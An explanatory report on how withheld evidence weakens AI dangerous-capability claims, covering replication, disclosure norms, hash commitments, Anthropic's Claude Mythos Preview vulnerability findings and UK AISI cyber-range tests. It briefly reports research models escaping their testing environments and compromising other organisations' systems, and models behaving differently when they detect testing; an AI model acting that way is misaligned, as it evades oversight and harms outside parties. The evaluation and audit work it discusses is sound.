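# Reproducibility and credibility of AI dangerous-capability claims whose evidence is withheld

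## What replication requires and what secrecy removes

Companies that build large AI models, and the government institutes that test them, regularly report the results of dangerous-capability evaluations. These evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or building a biological weapon, or can help a person do it. Companies usually publish the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model and describes its tests. Some also publish periodic risk reports, which argue how much danger their models pose. The results matter because many developers have adopted safety policies that call for stricter safeguards, or for holding a model back, at certain levels of capability. A threshold claim is a statement that a model is above or below such a level.

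Developers withhold much of the evidence for these claims, including test questions, methods, transcripts and sometimes whole findings. They often do so because publication would create an information hazard, a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. For example, publishing a model's working recipe for a nerve agent would prove that the model can write one, but it would also give readers the recipe. Outsiders who never see the evidence cannot repeat the work and often cannot criticise it in detail, so their judgement of the claim depends largely on how much they trust the people making it.

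Thorsten Holz, scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, opens his August 2026 *Science* article, *Who checks what AI can do?*, by remarking that the most important findings about frontier AI are "also the hardest to verify". In the preceding weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models had got beyond their intended testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. The inability to discover incidents is especially worrying, because outsiders can doubt a claim they cannot check but cannot ask about an incident that nobody has announced.

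### The parts of an evaluation

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, uses "evaluation" to mean the complete process of measuring a model, from the test conditions to the way the testers report the result. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed list of what a reader needs. It is a reporting standard of 28 criteria, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues revised after comments from 23 outside experts. The standard covers only reporting, so a poor test can satisfy it if the testers describe the test fully.

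To repeat a result, an outsider needs the same model version and has to know which safeguards were running. Before release, companies may test several snapshots that the public does not get, including some not trained to refuse harmful requests. Released models also change. *The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026), a critique of claims about machine reasoning, lists continuous updates among the obstacles to reproducing a result.

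Developers also commonly withhold all of the test items, meaning the questions or tasks and their answer key. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM criteria and found no example question in any of them. Anthropic described one private set of 33 questions on bioweapons so briefly that a reader could not tell whether it tested factual recall or planning ability. Three reports from one season are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

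Elicitation means the prompts, tools, budget and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. These choices can change scores considerably, so an outsider needs all the settings, including how many attempts the model had and how much computing it could use on each. None of the three companies disclosed all of these settings.

Multiple-choice answers are simple to score, but scoring anything longer is contentious. To check those scores, an outsider needs the rubric, the graders' qualifications and some measure of how often the graders agreed. If a second AI model does the grading, the outsider also needs its prompt. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that automated graders score models from their own family more generously. Prompt sets and graders' instructions typically stay private, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*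 (2026), a position paper that Vishwarupe, Flechais and other Oxford computer scientists addressed to one of the main machine-learning conferences.

The threshold is the score, or combination of results, at which the testers would change their verdict. An outsider needs to know what the threshold is, why the testers chose it and when they set it, because a threshold set after the results are known does not constrain the verdict. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests and OpenAI had set some internally, but Reed and colleagues found that no company stated what evidence would have overturned its conclusion. Human scores help a reader judge whether a threshold is sensible, but Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and came within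 plausible error of them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

The last step is to draw a conclusion from the scores, such as "the model remains below our threshold". This is a judgement, and outsiders need the testers' reasoning and any dissent among them to follow it. Little of this is dangerous to publish, but Vishwarupe and colleagues find almost no traceable method behind the broadest conclusions about risk.

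### Reproduction, replication and criticism

Reproduction means getting the same result again using the original materials and method. Replication means testing the same claim again with new materials or a different team. Readers can criticize a method without rerunning the experiment, but only if the paper describes the method in enough detail.

Suppose a company announces that its chatbot can diagnose bicycle faults as well as a trained mechanic, because it answered 43 of fifty multiple-choice questions correctly and mechanics average 40. A university group runs the test again with the same questions, prompts and version of the chatbot. The chatbot gets 43 again, so the result reproduces. Another group writes fifty new questions of the same kind, on which mechanics also average 40, and the chatbot gets 29. The claim has failed to replicate, perhaps because the original questions came from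 a repair forum in the chatbot's training data. The reverse could also happen. If the company had lost its prompts, the chatbot might have scored 38 in the university group's test, which would fail to reproduce the result, but 44 on new questions with better prompts, which would support the claim. A mechanic might also object that real customers don't supply four possible answers, and rerunning either test would not address that objection.

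OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent against 35 for o1. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have hit its ceiling. Even if OpenAI's figures were reproducible, they did not show this improvement, which was found because SecureBio owned the questions and could also test the models.

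Secrecy hinders some of these checks more than others. Outsiders cannot reproduce a result if the developer withholds the test items, but they can still replicate it with new questions if they have access to the model and a clear statement of the claim. For dangerous subjects, they must also find specialists who can write realistic questions, keep the answers secure and obtain a version of the model that does not refuse. Criticism requires the least disclosure, and a general description of the method seldom helps an attacker, so a developer's decision to withhold even that is hard to justify.

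### The norms at stake

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton set out the norms by which scientists hold one another to account. One is communal ownership of results, which means a discoverer keeps the credit for a finding but has no right to keep it secret. Another is organised scepticism, the habit of suspending judgement until colleagues have examined the evidence. This scepticism depends on communal ownership, because colleagues cannot examine evidence they do not have. Merton also held that scientists should judge a claim by impersonal criteria, but withholding the evidence pushes readers to judge it by who makes it.

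Machine learning researchers apply these norms by sharing code, trained models and data sets, and by measuring progress on common test sets. Since 2019 the main conferences have also adopted reproducibility checklists. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, awards separate badges for material that is publicly available, material that reviewers have examined, and results that others have validated. Authors may show proprietary material to reviewers without releasing it, so computer science already had a way to credit a partial check before anyone needed one for weapons tests.

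McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers present their evaluations in the style of scientific preprints but often leave out the basic detail that makes such papers credible. They cite cases from other industries in which only the seller controlled the evidence: Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years. Nothing suggests that AI companies have done the same with weapons tests, but outsiders could not have detected Volkswagen's manipulation from its published reports either.

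### Reasons for withholding

The reason developers cite most prominently for withholding evidence is the risk of misuse. This is a good reason to keep weapons questions, model answers and some elicitation methods from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a trusted reviewer. A specialist in dangerous pathogens learns little from a test question about them, so the remaining risk is a leak, which becomes more likely with every copy. That risk is a reason to limit the number of reviewers and have them read the material in secure rooms. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge, however, that even confidential review may not be feasible for some live tests of whether a model can help with weapons.

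Testers also keep items private so that later models cannot memorise the answers from training data. A reviewer who trains no models poses no such threat. Outside evaluators have the same worry about the developers whose models they test, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that any workable arrangement has to protect the secrets of both. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 pilot that showed this is possible. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute ran unpublished safety prompts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Encrypted prompts and model weights were processed inside a sealed computing environment, using code that the parties had approved beforehand, and only the institute could decrypt and grade the results. The prompts came from a general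 safety suite and the model was a small commercial one, so nobody has yet demonstrated the method on a weapons test.

Commercial secrecy covers elicitation techniques, tools and training details that a rival would want. It justifies excluding rivals from review, but for most other reviewers a confidentiality agreement and a check for conflicts of interest are enough protection.

Legal and security duties are the only reason for withholding evidence that can fully justify refusing a reviewer whom everybody trusts. A company may hold classified information, or may have promised confidentiality to a government or a supplier. The law or the contract then forbids disclosure until someone with authority permits it.

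McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer who omits hazardous details should give them to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. There are several ways to arrange such a check:

- Managed access is the release of sensitive data only to applicants whose identity and purpose someone has checked.
- In an external review, an outside body assesses a company's evidence and reasoning with the company's cooperation.
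- An adversarial audit sends in people who look for error or concealment and can publish what they find without the company's consent.
- A cleared panel is a group of independent experts who have permission to see secret material and who report a judgement to people who may not see it.
- A hash commitment is a short code that a developer computes from a document and publishes in advance, so that anyone can check the document against it after its release.

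Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors, too, should disclose their access and methods, because readers cannot interpret an audit without knowing both. They also argue that auditors who can only query a model and read its answers can scrutinise far less than those who can see its inner workings or its documentation.

### Why "can" and "cannot" need different evidence

One success that a competent person has checked proves that a model can do something. The checker needs the output, a way to tell that it works, and a record showing that the model rather than a human helper did the essential part. Mossel complains that published claims about AI reasoning often lack this record of human involvement. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) contrasts AI-written mathematical proofs, which anyone can check, with the testing incidents that only the laboratories could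 see. A dangerous success cannot be published like a proof, but a single trusted witness may be enough to establish it. One success does not show how often the model succeeds or how much each success costs.

The claim that a model cannot do something rests on failed attempts, so its strength depends on their number and quality. If a model fails a task in 100 independent attempts, the highest success rate *p* compatible with that record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level satisfies (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, which makes *p* about 3 per cent. At that rate, an attacker with the same set-up and another hundred attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation allows only for luck and does not account for an attacker with better prompts, better tools or more time.

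In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify the assumptions behind AI capability evaluations. Testers must have thought of the relevant threats, their test tasks must be fair substitutes for the real ones, and their elicitation must have come close to the model's best performance. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend each assumption. Vishwarupe and colleagues add, citing the 2026 International AI Safety Report, that models now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, so a model that fails a task in testing may still succeed at it in real use.

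A developer can avoid some of this by using a test that is easier than the real task. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert laboratory skill, while a higher score would be only slight evidence for it. Such a test can only "rule out" a danger. As models improve and pass the easier tests, developers can no longer use those tests to support a claim that the danger is absent.

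Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. Claims about uplift don't fit either pattern neatly. One person's success with the model proves little, because that person might have succeeded without it. Testers need a comparison group to show either that the model helps or that it doesn't.

Withholding evidence therefore weakens one kind of claim much more than the other. If a developer hides the details of a success but lets one qualified outsider confirm it, the claim that the model can do something keeps most of its support. A claim that a model cannot do something loses its main support when the developer hides how it tried to elicit the capability, and a company makes this kind of claim when it says that a model is below a threshold.

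### The evidential inversion

Vishwarupe and colleagues base a general argument on this situation. They write that in most of machine learning, the more consequential an empirical claim is, the more strongly researchers are expected to let others rerun it, but in frontier AI safety this relationship is often reversed. They call this an "evidential inversion" and present it as a ladder.

| Kind of claim | Consequence | Reproducibility, as Vishwarupe and colleagues rate it |
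|---|---|---|
| Standard result, such as image recognition | Low to moderate | High: code, trained model and fixed test set |
| General capability benchmark | Moderate | Moderate: questions often public |
| Pass rate on a safety test | High | Low: a summary figure only |
| Summary of expert attempts to get weapons help | Very high | Minimal: prose without a protocol |
| Overall conclusion about systemic risk | Shapes governance | Near zero: no traceable method |

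The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and the ladder varies the kind of claim as well as the amount of evidence withheld. Its lower rows report fewer numbers and more verdicts, and a verdict such as "safe enough" would be hard to reproduce even if every document were public. One example is also badly chosen, because it gives withheld prompts as the typical gap behind a HarmBench score, and HarmBench's prompts are public. The direction of the argument still seems right, and it fits the asymmetry between "can" and "cannot" claims. The authors propose a three-tier disclosure scheme that includes right-scaling, which means weakening a published claim to what the checkable evidence can support.

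Vishwarupe and colleagues take their figures from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention a smaller drop, of nine points, in a weighted average of flagship developers. Neither figure is strong evidence of a trend, because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators between the two editions, left only nine unchanged and scored a different set of companies.

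In the 2025 counts, twelve of the 13 companies had published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM had released the code and prompts that would let an outsider rerun them. Four companies evaluated risks before release and reported the results at release, but only IBM did so reproducibly. IBM says its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, far less than the systems that prompt worries about weapons. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because capability scores help to sell a model, while published risks may invite lawsuits.

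A weapons test could not safely meet the Index's standard of reproducibility, which requires public code and prompts, so some of the low counts reflect justified caution. Caution does not explain the rest, because most capability evaluations contain nothing hazardous, yet ten of the twelve companies that published them left out information needed to rerun them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, though that figure would not help an attacker.

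## Claude Mythos Preview and the software flaws Anthropic could not publish

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said was too good at breaking into software for general release. The company had good reason to withhold the evidence for this claim. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to the model so that they could fix their products before attackers had similar models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), also published on 7 April, set out the technical case.

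### The claim of 7 April

Carlini and colleagues described a few flaws and wrote that Anthropic had identified thousands more of high or critical severity, the top two of four grades. They also wrote that the model could find flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write programs, called exploits, that use those flaws to attack. Over 99 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, and Carlini and colleagues left these out because describing them would help attackers. Security researchers normally do the same, reporting a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and waiting for a fix before they publish.

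Carlini and colleagues did publish some evidence that specialists could check. They described three new flaws in full. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years. The third was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, for which the model also wrote a working exploit with no human help after the first request. The team also explained, step by step, two exploits for Linux flaws that other people had found and fixed more than a year earlier.

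Anthropic was also fairly open about failures. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, and several thousand scans of Linux produced no exploit that worked remotely.

Readers got a general description and a hash for about a dozen other findings, including browser exploits and a way past a phone's lock screen, and only a total for the remaining thousands. The published examples can't show that the model has found thousands of flaws, or that most of them are severe. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify.

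### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a fixed procedure that turns any document into a short code. Suppose a locksmith discovers that the weak part of a popular padlock is its plug, the cylinder that the key turns. The locksmith wants to get credit later without helping thieves now.

1. The locksmith computes a code. Number the letters from A = 1 to Z = 26, multiply each letter's number by its place in the word, and add the results. PLUG gives 16×1 + 12×2 + 21×3 + 7×4 = 131.
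2. The locksmith publishes 131 in a trade magazine and keeps the word secret.
3. Some months later, when the manufacturer has changed the design, the locksmith reveals the word.
4. Readers repeat the sum and compare. They also get 131, so they conclude that the locksmith had the word when the magazine came out.

This recipe is too weak to rely on. HASP, the metal strap that a padlock holds shut, also comes to 131, so a dishonest locksmith could have printed the number and waited to see which part failed. A thief could also narrow the secret down to a few parts by working out the number for each part on a list.

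Anthropic used a version of SHA-3, a public standard, that produces codes 224 binary digits long. There are 2^224 possible codes, or about 2.7 × 10^67, and changing one comma in a document gives a completely different code. To guess the secret, an attacker would have to guess a whole report or program exactly. Carlini and colleagues rely on the difficulty of working back from a code to its document. A separate property, the difficulty of finding any two documents with the same code, stops the company from swapping one document for another. Finding such a pair for this version of SHA-3 would take about 2^112 attempts, far more than any computer can make.

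### What an opened hash proves

Until Anthropic releases the documents, the hashes prove very little. Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that the files could be empty. Anyone can rule that out, because every empty file has the same SHA-3 hash and none of the 15 published hashes matches it, but the files could still contain gibberish.

A document that matches its hash must have existed when Anthropic published the hash. If it is a working exploit, specialists can run it against the old version of the software, which also establishes that the flaw was real. That is good evidence for one finding, but it leaves several things open:

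- Severity is a judgement about how people use the software and what an attacker would gain, and a hash only fixes the date of that judgement.
- Somebody else may have found the flaw first. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, counted 18 findings that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them.
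- A human expert or a different model could have written the document. Carlini and colleagues mention that another company got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, and the finished exploit would not reveal that help.
- The document does not record how many attempts failed.

A company could also publish hashes of many guesses and later reveal only the correct ones. Readers can guard against this only if they have the full list of hashes and a promise to reveal the document behind each one. Anthropic promised to replace each of its 15 hashes with a link to the document no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting the flaw.

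For any flaw that Anthropic had reported by 7 April, that limit expired on 20 August. On 17 July the post still showed all 15 hashes and no documents. Anthropic could probably have published the document behind one hash by then, because it covers a cryptography library flaw that became public on the morning of the announcement, and the company's usual wait after a patch was 45 days. Nobody appears to have reported the publication of any of the documents since July, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has kept its promise.

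Readers can check an April hash only against the exact file that Anthropic hashed, so publishing the flaw elsewhere does not let them verify it. The disclosure dashboard that Anthropic (2026) later set up, for example, lists a flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, that closely fits one of the April descriptions. But the dashboard's hashes cannot be matched to the April ones, because they use a longer version of SHA-3 on documents in a different format.

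### The 198 reports

The April post has no hashes for the thousands of other flaws. As evidence of these flaws' severity, Carlini and colleagues cited a sample of 198 of the model's reports that security contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of the reports and came within one grade in 98 per cent. Carlini and colleagues wrote that if the remaining findings were similar, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

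If the 198 reports were a random sample, sampling error would be modest. The standard error would be √(0.89 × 0.11 / 198), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval would be about 84 to 93 per cent by Wilson's method, which suits proportions near 100 per cent better than the simple textbook formula.

Nothing in the post suggests that the sample was random, though. Anthropic sorted the findings first and sent the most severe ones to the contractors. A sampling interval accounts for chance variation, but not for systematic differences between the sample and the other findings. The kind of flaw matters because a standard testing tool confirms memory errors almost perfectly, while Carlini and colleagues say they have no equivalent for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in unauthorized users.

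Suppose that 1,000 of 5,000 reports concern memory errors, and that contractors would agree with 89 per cent of the ratings on those reports but only half of the ratings on the other 4,000. A sample of memory errors alone would give an agreement rate of 89 per cent with a narrow confidence interval, although the rate for all 5,000 reports would be 58 per cent.

Later figures suggest that selection made a real difference. By late May, Anthropic and six outside firms had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and more than 90 per cent were real flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Reviewers confirmed about 1,094 of the 1,752 (62 per cent) as high or critical, according to news coverage reposted as Anti-Abuse's *Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing Reveal Thousands of Severe Flaws*.

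The November dashboard shows a much better result on a very similar measure. Of 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, outside firms kept 1,373 (96 per cent) in those two grades. This is probably because the comparison covers only findings on Anthropic's disclosure ledger, the list of flaws that it has reported or plans to report, and the company puts severe flaws first. A finding that a firm downgraded to medium was therefore less likely to be included in the comparison.

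Even in this favourable set, agreement on critical findings was poor. Claude rated 302 findings as critical, and the firms upheld 170 of them, or 56 per cent. Exact agreement across all 1,868 findings was still 88 per cent, almost the same as in April, because more than half were rated high by both Claude and the firms. The April figure of "over a thousand" critical flaws is therefore less credible than the broader claim about high and critical flaws together.

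Maintainers were more critical of Claude's severity ratings than the firms were. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by early September, Garrity found that Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two grades and the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Anthropic replies that many projects have their own severity rules, which are not available to the model when it rates a flaw. That reasonably explains some of the gap, but the April post did not mention that maintainers might put far fewer flaws in the top grades.

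### The disclosure dashboard

Anthropic launched the dashboard on 22 May. The next day, Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* that it showed 1,596 reported flaws in 281 open-source projects. The latest known count is from 2 November, and EconoTimes was still citing those totals on 30 November in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

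| Stage | Findings on 2 November | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | About 17 per cent of candidates |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | Real flaws, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers will probably not fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 without it |
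| Acknowledged | 3,635 | The maintainer has replied |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainer has released a fix |

These numbers cannot confirm the April claim about Mythos Preview. They combine the output of several Claude models and date back to November 2025, five months before the announcement. They also cover only open-source software, while the April claim included commercial products. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws. No public ledger lists the flaws the partners found.

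The firms judged 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed to be valid, but Anthropic does not choose findings for review at random, and nobody outside the company knows the rate for the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to check them.

The rate has also risen by more than new reviews alone can explain. On 26 August the dashboard listed 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 valid ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By November the reviewed total had risen by 1,368 and the valid total by 1,433. Because the valid total rose by 65 more than the reviewed total, either at least 65 earlier verdicts changed or Anthropic altered what it counts. Anthropic's *About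 this dashboard* (2026) explains that three other totals fell between October and November mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, but it does not mention this discrepancy.

Outside review has become less common as the number of reports has grown. In April Carlini and colleagues said that contractors validated every report before it was sent, and promised to announce any relaxation of this practice in advance. By November 63 per cent of reports had gone to maintainers without that check. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. According to the dashboard, the unreviewed reports may contain false positives.

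The patches are the best evidence in the table, because a maintainer who releases a fix has usually accepted that something was wrong, and Anthropic does not control that decision. The 629 patches cover 12 per cent of the reported flaws. Most of the unpatched reports may also be genuine, since maintainers are short of time and receive many reports, so the percentage is better read as a minimum than as a success rate. Outsiders cannot yet trace all of these fixes, because the ledger marked only 217 entries as fixed on the same date. Anthropic may be holding back the others until their disclosure periods end.

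### The ledger and its dates

The ledger extends the April method from 15 documents to 7,349 entries, each with its own hash. Once the disclosure period for a flaw ends, Anthropic publishes the document, and anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the ledger entry. The document contains the description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings as they stood when Anthropic computed the hash, so the company cannot revise a rating later without detection. The listed contents do not include which model found the flaw or how many runs the search took.

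Anthropic also says that it never removes a hash. Withdrawn findings stay on the ledger, marked as withdrawn, which is a good defence against selective opening. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries in September against 202 fixed ones and took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's rate of valid findings. But not every withdrawal is a false alarm, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits the document and gives it a new hash.

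The dates are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes each "date committed" from its own records and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A hash proves only that a document existed by the day someone outside the company could first see the hash. According to a mirrored copy of the dashboard, Anthropic wrote in May that the commitment date could be proved, but the November version no longer includes this claim. The ledger had received only two bulk updates by September, so months could pass between a hash's stated date and its publication. The April hashes have stronger dates because they appeared in a widely read post on a known day. Anthropic could fix the problem by sending each new hash to an independent public log as soon as it computes it.

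Commitments also help only if the company opens them on time. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found ten sealed entries in June that were already past the 90-day limit. Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, allows the company to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the limit for serious flaws will fall to 30 days in 2027 because other people with AI tools are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. Outsiders should then be able to check more findings sooner.

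### The sceptics' case

*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, an essay on the blog flyingpenguin, appeared within a week of the announcement. It complains that the model's 244-page system card devotes seven pages to cybersecurity and contains no count of new flaws, no severity breakdown, no false-positive rate and no entries from CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The essay also objects that the figure of "thousands" appeared only in Anthropic's announcements, and that no Glasswing partner had confirmed any specific finding.

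The essay's sharpest criticism concerns evidence that Anthropic did publish. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits for the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, while Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts. The essay points out that the 181 came from 250 runs on crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, in a test without some of the browser's defences. Nearly all used the same two flaws, and without those the success rate fell from 72.4 to 4.4 per cent.

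This is a fair correction for anyone who took 181 exploits to mean 181 flaws. The essay goes too far in concluding that the model has no real advantage over earlier ones, because Opus 4.6 had the same flaws to work with and almost always failed to exploit them. Still, the author could make the criticism without access to the model because the system card described the method in enough detail.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was more measured. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, he and David Lie accepted that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but called the published examples a "highlight reel". They wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms, and found the 89 per cent agreement impressive but incomplete. Other researchers had found that similar models which catch nearly every real flaw also report plausible flaws in correct code. Schneier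 and Lie asked for independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academics. Schneier was still unconvinced in June, after Anthropic's first progress report. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), on the same site, he complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic's answer to requests for detail was "trust us".

Anthropic has since answered several of these complaints. The dashboard gives counts, severity ratings from up to three assessors and a list of public CVE records. That list now includes the FreeBSD flaw, which Garrity had found missing from the ledger in June. Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms in May. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* noted that Cloudflare's chief security officer had already written publicly about Cloudflare's experience with the model.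 Help Net Security reported that Cloudflare and Mozilla had each found hundreds of flaws in their own code.

Outsiders have also studied the model's general ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found an improvement over earlier models, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found a major advance in writing exploits. However, this work used other tests and did not check the withheld flaws.

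Other complaints still apply. Garrity objected in June and September that the ledger omits the scoring details behind each severity rating, so readers cannot tell why Claude rates flaws higher than maintainers do. The firms that review the findings work for Anthropic, which decides what they see, so their reviews are not the independent audit that Schneier and Lie requested.

The false-alarm rate among unreviewed candidates is also unknown, although Anthropic could measure it without revealing any flaws. An outside body could draw 400 candidates at random, have specialists check each one in confidence, and publish only the share that proved real. A sample of that size would be enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points.

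## Outside tests of Mythos Preview by the UK AI Security Institute and others

Outsiders could not inspect most of the flaws that Anthropic withheld, but some outsiders could test the model or compare its published scores with those of other models. Anthropic had claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward at both finding software flaws and writing exploits for them. An attacker needs both skills, but a model can improve much more at one than at the other.

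### Tests before release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Mythos Preview before the announcement. It began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. AISI sorts these exercises into four levels of difficulty and gave recent models an average of five runs. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

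These exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model must work its way through. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from runs on the range, reports that the steps are grouped into nine milestones and that the models had a standard set of security tools.

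Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). It was the first model to finish, doing so three times, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when its budget ran out, so AISI expected a larger budget to produce better results.

Three successes in ten leave the model's reliability uncertain, because the 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 60 per cent.

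From this evidence, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it access. The range had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

AISI was equally careful in interpreting the model's failure to finish Cooling Tower, a range that includes equipment that controls industrial machinery. It did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and never reached the rest.

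### A checker with private tests

AISI has described its ranges in a paper but apparently has not released them, so the public cannot repeat its tests either. AISI does not sell the model and gave readers a second opinion on Anthropic's claims, but they still have to trust its set-up and scoring.

Comparisons between models are easier to trust than single scores. AISI tests models from several companies on the same range, so a range that is too easy is too easy for all of them. This protects the ranking from many design mistakes, but not from one that favors a particular model.

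Absolute scores have no such protection. In April, AISI put Mythos Preview's success rate on expert exercises at 73 per cent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in AISI's later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview scored 68.6 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4. The drop of about four points for Mythos Preview could come from different exercises, a different budget, or chance. Outsiders can't tell which without the exercises and the run records.

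### The setup error in Zero Energy

When tests are private, readers depend on the tester to report its own mistakes. AISI reported mistakes of its own in December 2026, when it published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range. According to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether models could discover a way through a company network whose builders had not planted one. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design.

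Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 78 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is a much firmer result than three out of ten. Constantin adds that AISI saw the results as support for OpenAI's own claim that both Astra models reach its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

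AISI also disclosed that a mistake in the network's configuration had let the models reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines on the outer edge, according to its explanation quoted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The runs therefore show that the models could take control once those systems were within reach, but not that they could have got that far on a correctly configured network. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the mistake would not explain the difference between the models.

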